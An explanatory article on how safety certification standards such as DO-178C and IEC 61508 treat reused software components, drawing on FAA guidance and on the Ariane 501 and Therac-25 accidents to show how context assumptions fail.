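# Qualification of reused components in safety-critical certification

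## What safety certification asks of a reused component

Qualification of reused components means deciding how much to trust software, tools and simulation models built for one project when they are used in another. In typical cases, an avionics company buys an operating system that already runs in another company's cockpit displays, a car maker carries braking software over from one model to the next, or a maker of infusion pumps builds on a communications library that volunteers wrote for other purposes. According to O'Reilly's *Software Reuse*, a chapter in a textbook on safety-critical software, most aviation software projects derive from existing systems, and entirely new avionics are rather rare.

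A reused component comes with test results, design documents and perhaps years of operation, and somebody has to decide how much of that evidence still counts. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 62304 covers the software in medical devices. The four standards differ considerably in vocabulary and in how much work they allow a manufacturer to skip, but they all treat safety as a property of a whole system in use.

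### Approval belongs to the whole system

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies "products", which are aircraft, engines and propellers according to its *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware*. Manufacturers can also seek authorization for equipment under a technical standard order (TSO). Neither route is open to software alone. Marty Gasiorowski, who managed certification of Honeywell's Primus Epic avionics, said of operating systems in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) that "there's no way to get a TSO for it", since TSOs apply to avionics functions and hardware.

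An operating system by itself harms nobody. If it delivers data a twentieth of a second late, the delay may be unnoticeable on a moving map but dangerous in a flight control loop. An engineer cannot tell which it will be by studying the operating system alone.

Under the FAA's advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004), written for DO-178C's predecessor DO-178B, the maker of a software component can receive a letter of acceptance for it. The FAA issues the letter only after it has certified a product, or authorized equipment, that contains the component. The letter warns later users that acceptance in one project is not approval in another. They must reassess installation, safety, operation, function and performance in their own application.

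The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 but leaves certification to independent bodies. Here too, the level of rigour applies to something larger than a component. The standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), assigns it to a safety function, such as "close the inlet valve when the tank pressure passes its limit", which requires a sensor, a controller, a program and a valve. An element such as the program has only a "systematic capability", a grade of confidence that it is free enough of built-in mistakes to serve in a function of a given level. Medical regulators likewise clear a device for an intended use, and a software library inside the device has no clearance of its own.

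### Failure by wear and failure by mistake

For a relay or a memory chip, engineers more or less measure the failure rate once and reuse it from project to project. They can do this because such parts suffer random hardware failures, in which physical degradation makes a part break unpredictably, but at a rate that can be estimated statistically.

A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs. The same part can have both kinds of failure. The ILO (International Labour Organization) Encyclopaedia gives the example of a safety system's input card, which can fail because something on it breaks, but also because the requirements were wrong, its software has a fault, or it was poorly protected against humidity.

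The classic remedy for random failure is a spare. If two channels fail independently, the chance of losing both is the product of their separate chances of failure, which is much smaller than either chance alone when both are small. In an example from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), one failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being already present but hidden, and the other occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The combination then occurs at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is the target for catastrophic failures.

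Now put the same program in both channels. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and for two copies of one program that receive the same input, the last factor is 1 or close to it. If the input that exposes the mistake turns up at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, both channels fail at that rate, a thousand times the target. A third copy changes nothing, and neither does a tenth. (Copies do sometimes survive each other, when their sensors or clocks differ slightly, but that is luck.) The spare computer still protects against a broken circuit board. It offers no protection against the mistake.

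Under the FAA's definitions, an applicant cannot count the copies separately, because any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent is treated as a single failure. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The process industry has a similar test. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection as independent only if it has no potential for common-cause failure with the other claimed layers.

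Systematic failures are also hard to measure. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of integrated or complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical because it would take too many tests. The FAA therefore uses what it calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Industrial and automotive practice likewise treats the two kinds of failure differently. Rajaram (2020) explains in a note for the chip maker Texas Instruments that semiconductor companies meet numerical metrics for random hardware failures and follow rigorous development processes to address systematic failures, which they leave out of the calculation.

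The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It still allows a manufacturer to claim that a safety function achieves its numerical target if the manufacturer has met every requirement in the standard. For software's share of the risk, this claim relies on a convention that the required effort is sufficient. The convention is based on industrial experience and judgement, and nobody has measured the actual failure rate.

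### Integrity levels

All four schemes have integrity levels, which are grades of rigour that rise with the harm a failure could do.

| Scheme | Levels, least to most demanding | What decides the level | Target failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation software (DO-178C) | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the resulting condition: no effect, minor, major, hazardous, catastrophic | For the condition, per flight hour: none for E, then 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ or less |
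| Industry (IEC 61508) | SIL 1 to 4 | Risk reduction that the safety function must deliver | Dangerous failures per hour: from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ (SIL 4). Per demand, for functions that rarely act: from 10⁻²–10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure to the situation, and how well people can control it | Random hardware failures only, per hour: below 10⁻⁷ (B and C) and 10⁻⁸ (D) |
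| Medical device software (IEC 62304) | A, B, C | Worst harm: none, non-serious injury, serious injury or death | None |

Aviation's lettered software levels go back to DO-178B, and Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) reproduces the list. The levels in DO-178C are consistent with those in DO-178B, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The engineers who analyse the aircraft's safety assign the level and give it to the software team.

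The rates in the aviation row apply to failure conditions, such as the loss of all attitude displays. The FAA defines them as averages, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Level A means that a program's developer met the full list of objectives for that level, not that the program has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Even for failure conditions, the FAA calls the rates guidelines, and meeting them is some evidence that a design complies but not necessarily enough.

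The scales also do not convert into one another. A is the strictest level for an aircraft but the mildest for a car or an infusion pump. Similar figures can still measure different things. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour for SIL 4, and the figure for aviation's level A is 10⁻⁹. But the SIL figure is for dangerous failures of one safety function, while the aviation figure is for a condition of the aircraft that may take failures in several systems to produce. The IEC sets 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest target for a safety function that a single system carries out, on the ground that relatively complex systems cannot currently achieve better. Aviation requires a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower for catastrophic conditions.

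The standards also use different factors to set their levels. A car hazard can get a lower ASIL because drivers can usually steer out of it or because the situation is rare, but DO-178C's levels have no direct counterpart to that reduction. A supplier with a certificate for one scheme therefore cannot look up its equivalent in another, and someone has to compare the underlying evidence.

### Supplier, integrator and credit

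Reuse divides the work between two parties. The supplier makes the component and the evidence that comes with it. The integrator puts the component into a system and answers for that system's safety. (The FAA distinguishes the integrator from the applicant, the company that seeks the certificate. They are sometimes the same firm, and "integrator" can stand for both.)

If the authority agrees, the integrator receives credit for a component's existing evidence, which means the authority accepts that the evidence meets a certification objective and nobody has to repeat the work. An objective is one item on a standard's list, such as showing that the code does what the requirements state. The FAA distinguishes between full credit, which leaves the integrator no work for that objective, partial credit, which leaves some, and no credit, which leaves all of it.

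Credit can be very valuable commercially. According to Aviation Today, an integrator can take credit for the supplier's earlier work without necessarily seeing it, which matters to a supplier who would rather not show its source code to customers. But the evidence rests on context assumptions, which are conditions the surrounding system must meet for the evidence to apply. An integrator who does not satisfy an assumption loses the credit that depends on it, even if the component is byte-for-byte identical to the one that flew before.

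### Four grounds for accepting reuse

Authorities and integrators have four broad grounds for relying on a component they did not see built. The wording and weight of these grounds vary between standards.

One question in certification is how the supplier developed the component. If the supplier worked at least as rigorously as the new use requires, the development records can be reused as evidence. The FAA has a conversion table for older aviation software, under which a program approved at Level 2 of DO-178A, the 1980s edition of the standard, satisfies levels B, C and D today but not level A. Such records show that the component meets its own requirements, but the supplier usually cannot establish whether those requirements are right for the new system.

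Performance in service can also serve as evidence. The FAA lets an applicant cite comparable experience on other airplanes to support the claim that equipment works properly, if the applicant shows that the experience is valid for the proposed installation. The relevance of that experience depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or situation occurs in a given use. For example, a million hours of level cruise provide almost no evidence about a routine that runs only when a landing goes wrong. Problems in service are easier to interpret than trouble-free operation, and the FAA has integrators search a program's history for safety-related service difficulties and open problem reports before they reuse it.

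Instead of proving that a component works, an integrator can show that its failure stays contained. For passenger entertainment equipment, for example, the FAA wants evidence that the equipment, working or broken, does not disturb important systems or endanger people directly, such as through fire or exposure to high voltage. It does not require proof that the films play. In software, failures can be contained by partitioning, which keeps one program from overwriting another's memory or using up its processor time. Containment suits components of obscure origin because the integrator needs to know little about their internals, but it does not help when people depend on the component's function.

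The remaining ground is that something else checks the component's output. A monitor may compare a computed value with an independent measurement, or a test team may run the finished program that a compiler produced and so catch the compiler's errors along with other errors. Trust in the check must then be justified, instead of trust in the component. If an unnoticed failure would be catastrophic, the FAA wants the combination of that failure and a failure of the warning to be "extremely improbable", the FAA's term for the 10⁻⁹ class.

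Development records and service history can be reused with the component if their assumptions still hold. Containment and checking cannot be fully reused because they are features of the surrounding system, so the integrator has to build them and show that they work in each new system. Most arguments for reuse combine the four, and a weak development record is often accepted if the partition around the component is strong.

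### World models

A reused component can also be a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's environment responds to the system's actions. Engineers use this model to prove safety claims. For example, a proof that a vehicle never hits a pedestrian needs a model of how pedestrians move, and the proof's reliability depends on how accurate that model is.

The term in this sense comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who want proofs of this kind for AI systems. They ask that a world model come with a stated domain of applicability, because the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time. Engineers have already written such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Models for systems that deal with people or whole economies seem far harder to write, and developers would have an obvious reason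 to share one that took years to build and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft and medical devices as examples of the rigour that AI should have to meet. In both fields, a component gains acceptance only as part of a particular system. They also write that the right level of detail in a world model depends on the safety specification and the context in which the AI system operates. This is close to the FAA's reason for making each project examine a reused component afresh. Could anyone qualify a world model once for many projects, and if so, what would each project still have to show?

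## How a sound component fails in a new setting

Computer scientists can write down a component's context assumptions exactly in an assume-guarantee contract, which helps separate teams design the parts of one system. The contract is a pair (A, G). A is what the component assumes about its environment, meaning everything outside it, including other equipment and the people who operate it. G is what the component guarantees if the environment satisfies A.

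In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), A and G are both sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a full record of how the relevant quantities change over time, for example every speed and sensor reading during one flight. Write C for the set of behaviours that the component allows. The component fulfils its contract if

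C ∩ A ⊆ G

which means that whenever the component runs under conditions within A, the result lies within G.

Now let E be the set of behaviours that a new environment can produce. If E lies entirely within A, then

C ∩ E ⊆ C ∩ A ⊆ G

and the guarantee carries over without any new work on the component. If even one behaviour in E lies outside A, the first step fails. The component may still work, but the contract gives no reason to expect it.

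A supplier can make a component easier to reuse by widening its assumptions, A, to cover more environments, or more useful by making its guarantees, G, stricter. Either change gives a "refinement" of the old contract, and any component that meets the refined contract also meets the original.

To check that E lies within A, an integrator needs to know both sets. The plans for the new system describe E, at least roughly, but A has to come from the supplier. If nobody wrote A down, the integrator can try to reconstruct it from the code or rely on the component's service history, which is relevant only to the extent that the old operational profile resembles the new one.

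### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds after main engine ignition, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

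Before launch, part of this software aligns the unit's sensors by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation is valid only while the rocket is standing still, but the engineers let it run for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a normal alignment. They did so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would be the same as on earlier Arianes. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

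The alignment calculation produces a number called horizontal bias, or BH, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, and any value above 32,767, the most such an integer can hold, causes an error. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they aimed to keep the computer's workload to 80% and believed these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

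For Ariane 4 they were right about BH. Its trajectory could not bring the value near the limit during those 40 seconds. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If H0 is the moment of the ignition command, the assumption that failed was

−32,768 ≤ BH(t) ≤ 32,767 for every t from H0 − 3 s to H0 + 47 s

where the interval is the 50 seconds for which the alignment function ran. BH is internal to the unit, so A, as a condition on the environment, is the set of trajectories that keep BH in this range. Ariane 4's trajectories were in the set. Ariane 5's left it 36.7 seconds after H0, when the function had about ten seconds left to run.

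The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed first. The active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any such error, which is sensible if the cause is a broken part and a working spare is available. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

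In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) called this "a reuse specification error". They report that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code, where they would have written it as a condition that every caller must meet. The board found that partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the conversion unprotected, and that the volume of documentation hid this decision from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. A reviewer comparing E with A would therefore have struggled to find A in the documentation and would not have found E in the requirements.

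### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

AECL had earlier worked with a French company, CGR, on two machines called the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older CGR designs with a computer added for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its own interlocks, which are devices that block the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks. Its engineers adapted the Therac-6 software for the new machine and borrowed Therac-20 routines for electron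 treatment.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's textbook on software safety, explains that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbs much of the radiation. A turntable puts the right equipment in the path for each mode. If the turntable is in the wrong position for the beam, nothing reduces the dose.

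In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. One routine read the mode from a shared variable to position the turntable, and another read it separately to set the beam's operating parameters. If the operator changed the mode after the second routine had finished, the turntable could end up in position for electrons with the beam still set for X-rays. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but Leveson and Turner report that later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later. The same sequence of events occurred at the hospital in April, and a second patient died.

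The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started. This sometimes happened three times a week, and then not again for months. He experimented and found that certain ways of editing the treatment data triggered the error. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the error injured nobody.

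The set notation makes it easier to see why the old machine's good record was so misleading. Parts connected to each other can do only what all of them allow, so the behaviours of a whole machine are the intersection of the behaviours of its parts, as in *Pacti* (2023), a paper on software for reasoning about contracts. Let S be the behaviours that the software allows, H those that the interlocks allow, and G the behaviours in which nobody gets an overdose. The Therac-20's years of use supported the claim that

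S ∩ H ∩ E ⊆ G

Removing H leaves the larger set S ∩ E. The Therac-20's record did not show that this larger set also lay within G, because the record was for the whole machine, not for its code alone.

In contract terms, the software assumed that separate hardware would block the beam if the turntable and the beam settings disagreed. Relying on such an assumption is acceptable. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) allows one component's guarantee to meet another's assumption within the same system, but somebody has to record the dependence. AECL apparently produced very little documentation for the software, and its quality assurance manager seems not to have known that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

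AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded remaining software errors on the grounds that simulator testing and field use had already reduced them. It still gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

Leveson and Turner, like the certification standards, treat safety as a property of the system, and they conclude that rewriting the whole program may in many cases be safer than reusing it. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, adds that overconfidence in reuse is still rampant and is reflected in some government standards. Jézéquel and Meyer are more open to reuse, provided that the component comes with a precise specification. The two accidents do not settle the disagreement. A new program for Ariane 5 would probably not have run an alignment function in flight, but it would also have had new mistakes and no flight history.

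### Three ways an assumption fails

The Therac-25's software depended on the older machine's interlocks, and apparently nobody had written that down. Even a conscientious integrator cannot check an undocumented assumption until somebody discovers it, for example by asking what the older machine did when its software went wrong.

On Ariane, the engineers knew the limit on BH (the horizontal bias variable) and had reasoned about it, but they did not compare it with the new trajectory. This omission is much easier to correct, since the trajectory data existed and a reviewer needed only to know that the two should be compared.

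An assumption can also be true when the integrator checks it and become false later. At Tyler, the Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first serious accident. The operator had become faster with practice, and fast editing triggered the fault. The way people used the machine could move outside A without any change to the machine or its software. In Chicago, the environment changed with each new class of students. A check at installation can't protect against this drift, so somebody has to keep checking the assumptions while the system is in use.

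An assumption that was once true can become false through a new design or through a gradual change in how people use the system. The limit on BH had also been true once, which is probably why so few people questioned it. A new rocket at least goes through design reviews, where someone could have asked about the limit, but no review is triggered when a typist gradually gets faster.

### Incomplete lists

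Jézéquel and Meyer argued that a written precondition would probably have prevented the Ariane crash. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, objected that almost any extra care in that part of the software would have prevented it. Wes Groleau, an engineer at Hughes Defense Communications, agreed in the same exchange that designers should document the restrictions their choices create, but thought the resulting list "nearly guaranteed to be incomplete".

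Groleau is right, and the notation does not solve the problem. The behaviours in A are records of particular quantities, and a person has to choose which ones. If typing speed is not among them, no version of A can rule out fast typing. The programmer would have to suspect that typing speed mattered before setting a limit on it.

A supplier can state the conditions under which it has shown the component to work and treat everything else as outside the contract, so it does not need a complete list of dangers. If the stated set falls within the true A, any environment that fits the stated set also fits A, and the only loss is that the supplier turns away some uses that would have been fine. The Ariane board wanted this kind of "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed that one would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. It also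 told the project to search its flight software for implicit assumptions about the values of quantities. Stated limits help less when nobody thought to mention the relevant quantity.

Integration tests can catch some of those cases even if testers do not know A, because testers run the real component under conditions as close as possible to the new environment and check whether G holds. The FAA's rule that each project must reassess a reused component in its own installation has a similar purpose. The Ariane engineers had planned to include the real inertial units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier qualification or use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, engineers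 ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

One test run on the planned trajectory would probably have exposed the fault, since the rocket was flying normally until the units shut down. Faults triggered by rare combinations of events are harder to catch. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant hours of use.

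People may still notice problems in operation that tests miss, if reports of trouble reach someone who can connect them. The physicist at Tyler said AECL told him it knew of no overexposures by the machine, although an accident had occurred in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. Leveson and Turner describe a stricter arrangement at the US Air Force, which requires its space contractors to tell users a system's operating limits and to report earlier failures of that system and of others with similar hardware. The contractors must keep this history up to date for as long as the system is in use.

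Software can also check its own assumptions as it runs. Ken Garlington, another critic of Jézéquel and Meyer, pointed out that such checks change a program's timing. If engineers switch them off after testing, the program that flies differs from the one they tested. A check is also useful only if the system can do something safe when the check fails. The Therac-20's circuits could keep the beam off. The Ariane unit also detected its own error, but it shut itself down, as specified, while the rocket still needed attitude data to fly. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead.

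## Reusable software components in civil aviation

Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers previously developed software, usually a manufacturer's own program being moved to a new aircraft or computer. AC 20-148, the FAA's December 2004 circular on reusable software components, lets a supplier offer an accepted component and its evidence to other companies. Both routes require a comparison of the old and new conditions, which nobody made for Ariane 5.

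### Previously developed software under DO-178C

Unmodified software can need new certification work when the aircraft, the processor or the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) changes. In each case the developer must also assess what the software's unresolved problem reports mean in the new setting. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists this requirement as an addition in DO-178C.

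When only the aircraft changes, a safety assessment first determines which software level the new installation needs. If the program already meets that level and the crew will use the equipment in the same way, the original approval can usually stand. In Order 8110.49, the FAA (2003) gave its engineers an example of a change in use. An air data computer, which calculates altitude and airspeed from air pressure, has flown on piston-engined aircraft below 14,500 feet and is then installed on a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. Although the software is identical, the FAA wanted a new demonstration that it met DO-178B. The FAA also told engineers to refuse any reuse that went beyond a previously approved range of data, a test that Ariane 5's trajectory would have failed if the range had been recorded.

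A new compiler or compiler setting can produce different machine instructions from the same source code. Reviews of the source code still count, but tests of the old instructions are weak evidence about the new ones. Some developers use an autocode generator, which writes source code from a model. If they change the generator or its options, the source code may change too, and they have to analyse the effect.

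When reused software moves to a new processor, the developer must identify which parts of the program to change and which hardware/software integration tests to repeat. The FAA notes that DO-178C was written with the expectation that developers would repeat at least a minimal set of these tests every time. For other new hardware, the developer must similarly identify the affected modules and interfaces.

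Moving a component to a higher software level can be the most laborious kind of reuse. The developer compares the existing records with the objectives for the new level and fills the gaps. For example, a line of code might sound an alarm if the pressure is high and the valve is shut. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test with both conditions true is enough. At level B, the tests must also make the decision both true and false, so the developer needs a second test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests in total: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Extra tests are straightforward to write, but missing design records are harder to supply because somebody has to reconstruct them from the code.

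### Software approved under older standards

Much of the software in service predates DO-178C. The FAA's AC 20-115D and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) give manufacturers nearly identical procedures for reusing this older software. EASA harmonised its text with the FAA's as far as practicable.

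The applicant searches the program's service history for safety-related problems, plans how to resolve any it finds, and then checks the software level. If the old level is too low for the new installation, the applicant must upgrade the program and the processes behind it. If the service history and software level are both satisfactory and the program needs no modification, the original approval may serve as the basis for the new one.

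A program that needs modification requires a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change could affect and what the developer must verify again. The developer can still work to the old standard if it has maintained the original plans, processes and software environment, but it may not then claim that the program satisfies DO-178C. To make that claim, the developer has to update its processes, including those for qualifying tools under DO-330.

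Converting old software levels into new ones takes judgement. The FAA's 2003 conversion table left the case of DO-178A Level 2 software at level B for further analysis, but the more lenient 2017 table accepts it.

### Stating credit objective by objective

These procedures work best inside one company, because it already owns the records. Before 2004, no FAA procedure let a supplier selling to several companies carry accepted data directly from one customer to another. The supplier had to either resubmit its data and repeat the work for each system, or trace the data back through an earlier approval and argue that it was still valid.

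AC 20-148 requires the supplier, the integrator, the applicant and the FAA to agree at the start that the component is meant for reuse. The supplier writes a certification plan for the component alone. For each objective that applies at the component's software level, the plan states:

- whether the supplier seeks full, partial or no credit
- what it assumes about how others will use the component
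- which evidence supports the claim
- what work remains for the integrator

Credit is only partial if any work remains, even if the supplier has spelled out every step.

The table below is an invented example for a real-time operating system, which shares a processor among programs so that each runs on time.

| Objective | Credit | Supplier's evidence | Assumptions | Left for the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
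| Source code meets the detailed requirements | Full | Code reviews | Identical source code | Nothing beyond confirming the assumption |
| Compiled program meets the operating system's requirements | Partial | Test results from the supplier's own board | Same compiler, compiler options and processor type | Rerun the listed tests on the new computer |
| Compiled program is compatible with the target computer | Partial | Timing and memory figures from the supplier's board | Same compiled program; hardware within stated limits | Measure timing and memory use with all applications running |
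| Tests cover the links between software components | Partial | Analysis of links inside the operating system | Applications use only the documented interface | Analyse and test links to each application |
| Requirements comply with the system's requirements | None | None | None | Trace system requirements to the operating system and review the match |

If an integrator keeps the source code and the processor but turns on a stronger compiler optimisation, the credit in the first row still applies because the reviewers read source code. The assumptions in the second and third rows fail, so the supplier's test results and timing figures no longer earn credit. The integrator may still be able to use the supplier's test cases, but it must run all the relevant ones and repeat all the timing measurements. The last row doesn't change because it gave no credit originally.

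### What the supplier usually cannot show

Most gaps in a real table arise because the supplier has not seen the final system. The supplier can time its scheduler on one board, but the longest delay on another board depends on the memory, the data bus and the other programs competing for the processor. The integrator therefore usually has to analyze timing, memory and stack use, and test the software on its final hardware.

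The integrator also has to analyse data coupling and control coupling. Two pieces of software have data coupling when one depends on data that the other can affect, and control coupling when one influences whether or when the other runs. The Therac-25 had faulty data coupling between routines that separately read the treatment mode from a shared variable. A supplier can analyse the links within its own component but not its links with applications that another company has yet to write.

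The supplier and the integrator are both responsible for robustness testing, which means giving a component out-of-range or unexpected inputs. The supplier tests the component during development, and the integrator tests it in the new system, where different faults may produce different bad inputs. The integrator must also check that any partitioning works.

The supplier also most likely cannot trace its requirements to the system's requirements, because these differ from one aircraft to the next. The same problem affects "derived" requirements, which come from the supplier's own design choices. For instance, an operating system designer might decide to restart any program that overruns its time slot. That may suit a map display but be dangerous in a flight control program, and only someone with the aircraft's safety assessment can judge whether it is safe.

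Components built for many users often contain functions that a particular user doesn't need. The FAA calls these deactivated code, and the integrator must make sure that nothing can switch them on by accident. Ariane 5's alignment function was also unnecessary in flight, but it kept running.

### From the first project to the second

The FAA issues its acceptance letter after the first successful project. If that project is TSO equipment highly integrated into an aircraft, the FAA typically waits until it has approved the installation as well. The letter records the component's level, its limitations and the supplier's assumptions for each objective. It also summarises the extra work the first integrator did, including bench and aircraft tests, so the second integrator knows roughly what to expect.

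A second integrator can use the unchanged component within the letter's limits without the FAA reviewing the supplier's data again. Each new project still needs an assessment, and the FAA may re-examine the data if that assessment raises a concern.

Reuse therefore mainly reduces work on the supplier's existing data. FAA staff still read the letter, contact the office that handled the first acceptance, and check the new plans against the supplier's assumptions. The integrator must still confirm every assumption, complete the objectives that received partial or no credit, and investigate problems in service.

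If everyone agrees, the supplier can place some of its data, such as the source code, in escrow instead of giving it to customers, but the FAA must always be able to inspect it. The data must also remain available to support changes if the supplier goes out of business.

### When the component changes

The acceptance letter does not cover any changed version of the component. The supplier must analyse the change and gain acceptance again as part of another project. If an integrator changes the component without the supplier's help, the integrator becomes responsible for all the applicable objectives.

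The change impact analysis follows a change through requirements, code, tests, data flow, timing and memory. The FAA gives examples of results that could have an adverse effect:

- less than 5 percent of the memory remains free
- less than 10 percent of the processing time remains free, or the margin is unpredictable
- less than 5 percent of the input or output capacity remains free
- developers must redo more than half of the coverage analysis for data and control coupling

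For example, suppose an avionics computer repeats its work every 50 milliseconds and its programs need at most 44 milliseconds. The margin is 6/50, or 12 percent. An operating system update that adds 1.5 milliseconds reduces the margin to 4.5/50, or 9 percent, which is below the FAA's figure. Another computer whose programs need only 30 of every 50 milliseconds would still have a 37 percent margin after the same update. The supplier can't settle the timing question for all its customers at once, because the margin depends on the computer.

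The FAA gives no derivation for these figures, which serve more as prompts for closer examination than as pass marks. It had already used them in its 2003 order to help separate major changes from minor ones. That order ruled out using the number of changed lines to make the distinction. Changing an amplifier setting might count as minor if the new value stayed within a range that engineers had already tested and approved.

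An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. If one applies to any system containing the component, the supplier, the users and the FAA must work out how it affects other projects, and the component may lose its reusable status. This is partly why the supplier has to keep a list of its customers.

Under these rules, a supplier that repairs a small defect loses the letter for the repaired version, so it may prefer to leave the defect in place and describe it in a problem report. That can be reasonable if every integrator knows about the defect and can avoid it, which depends heavily on integrators reading the reports.

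### Integrated modular avionics

In older aircraft, each avionics function usually had its own computer. Integrated modular avionics runs many functions in separate partitions on shared computers. The FAA's *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (2007) cites the Boeing 777 as a successful example. Sharing makes the operating system more important, since it must meet the highest assurance level of any application it supports, as DDC-I's *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026) points out.

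RTCA published DO-297, a standard for integrated modular avionics, in November 2005, and the FAA's AC 20-170 covers its use. DO-297 allows incremental acceptance, in which the authority accepts parts of the system in stages. A developer can seek acceptance for a module, such as a computer with its core software, and for an application that will run on it. The authority then considers the assembled avionics system and its integration into the aircraft. DO-297 has separate tasks for changes and for reuse.

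Under AC 20-148, the accepted component is software, and its evidence weakens when the hardware changes. A module under DO-297 can include the hardware, so the developer can test the operating system on the computer that will fly. More of the timing and memory evidence should then carry over to the next aircraft, but its usefulness depends on keeping the same hardware. The module's developer cannot show that a particular mix of applications will fit on the module, so an integrator must still do that.

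Cary Spitzer, who chaired the committee that wrote DO-297, imagined a Thales application running on a Honeywell system, with companies testing only the parts they had changed. According to Aviation Today, such combinations were uncommon in 2005. The article also presented modular systems and reusable software components as complementary, since many pieces of a modular system could be reusable components.

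### Early users and the cost of reuse

The first acceptance letter was for a vocoder, a small piece of code that digitises and compresses speech for radio. Its maker, DVSI, supplied it to Rockwell Collins for a transceiver that gained certification on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800 in October 2004. The letter followed in January 2005, at level C. The acceptance was specific to the hardware, so using the vocoder in another radio would require some requalification.

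LynuxWorks then sought level A acceptance for its operating system LynxOS-178, a much larger undertaking. Collins had developed an almost identical system from an earlier LynuxWorks product and had already certified it in a cockpit display. LynuxWorks still had to show that it could run a level A development process itself. Mike DeWalt, a former FAA software specialist, said the real challenge was "extracting a component from the bowels of a project" and making it widely reusable.

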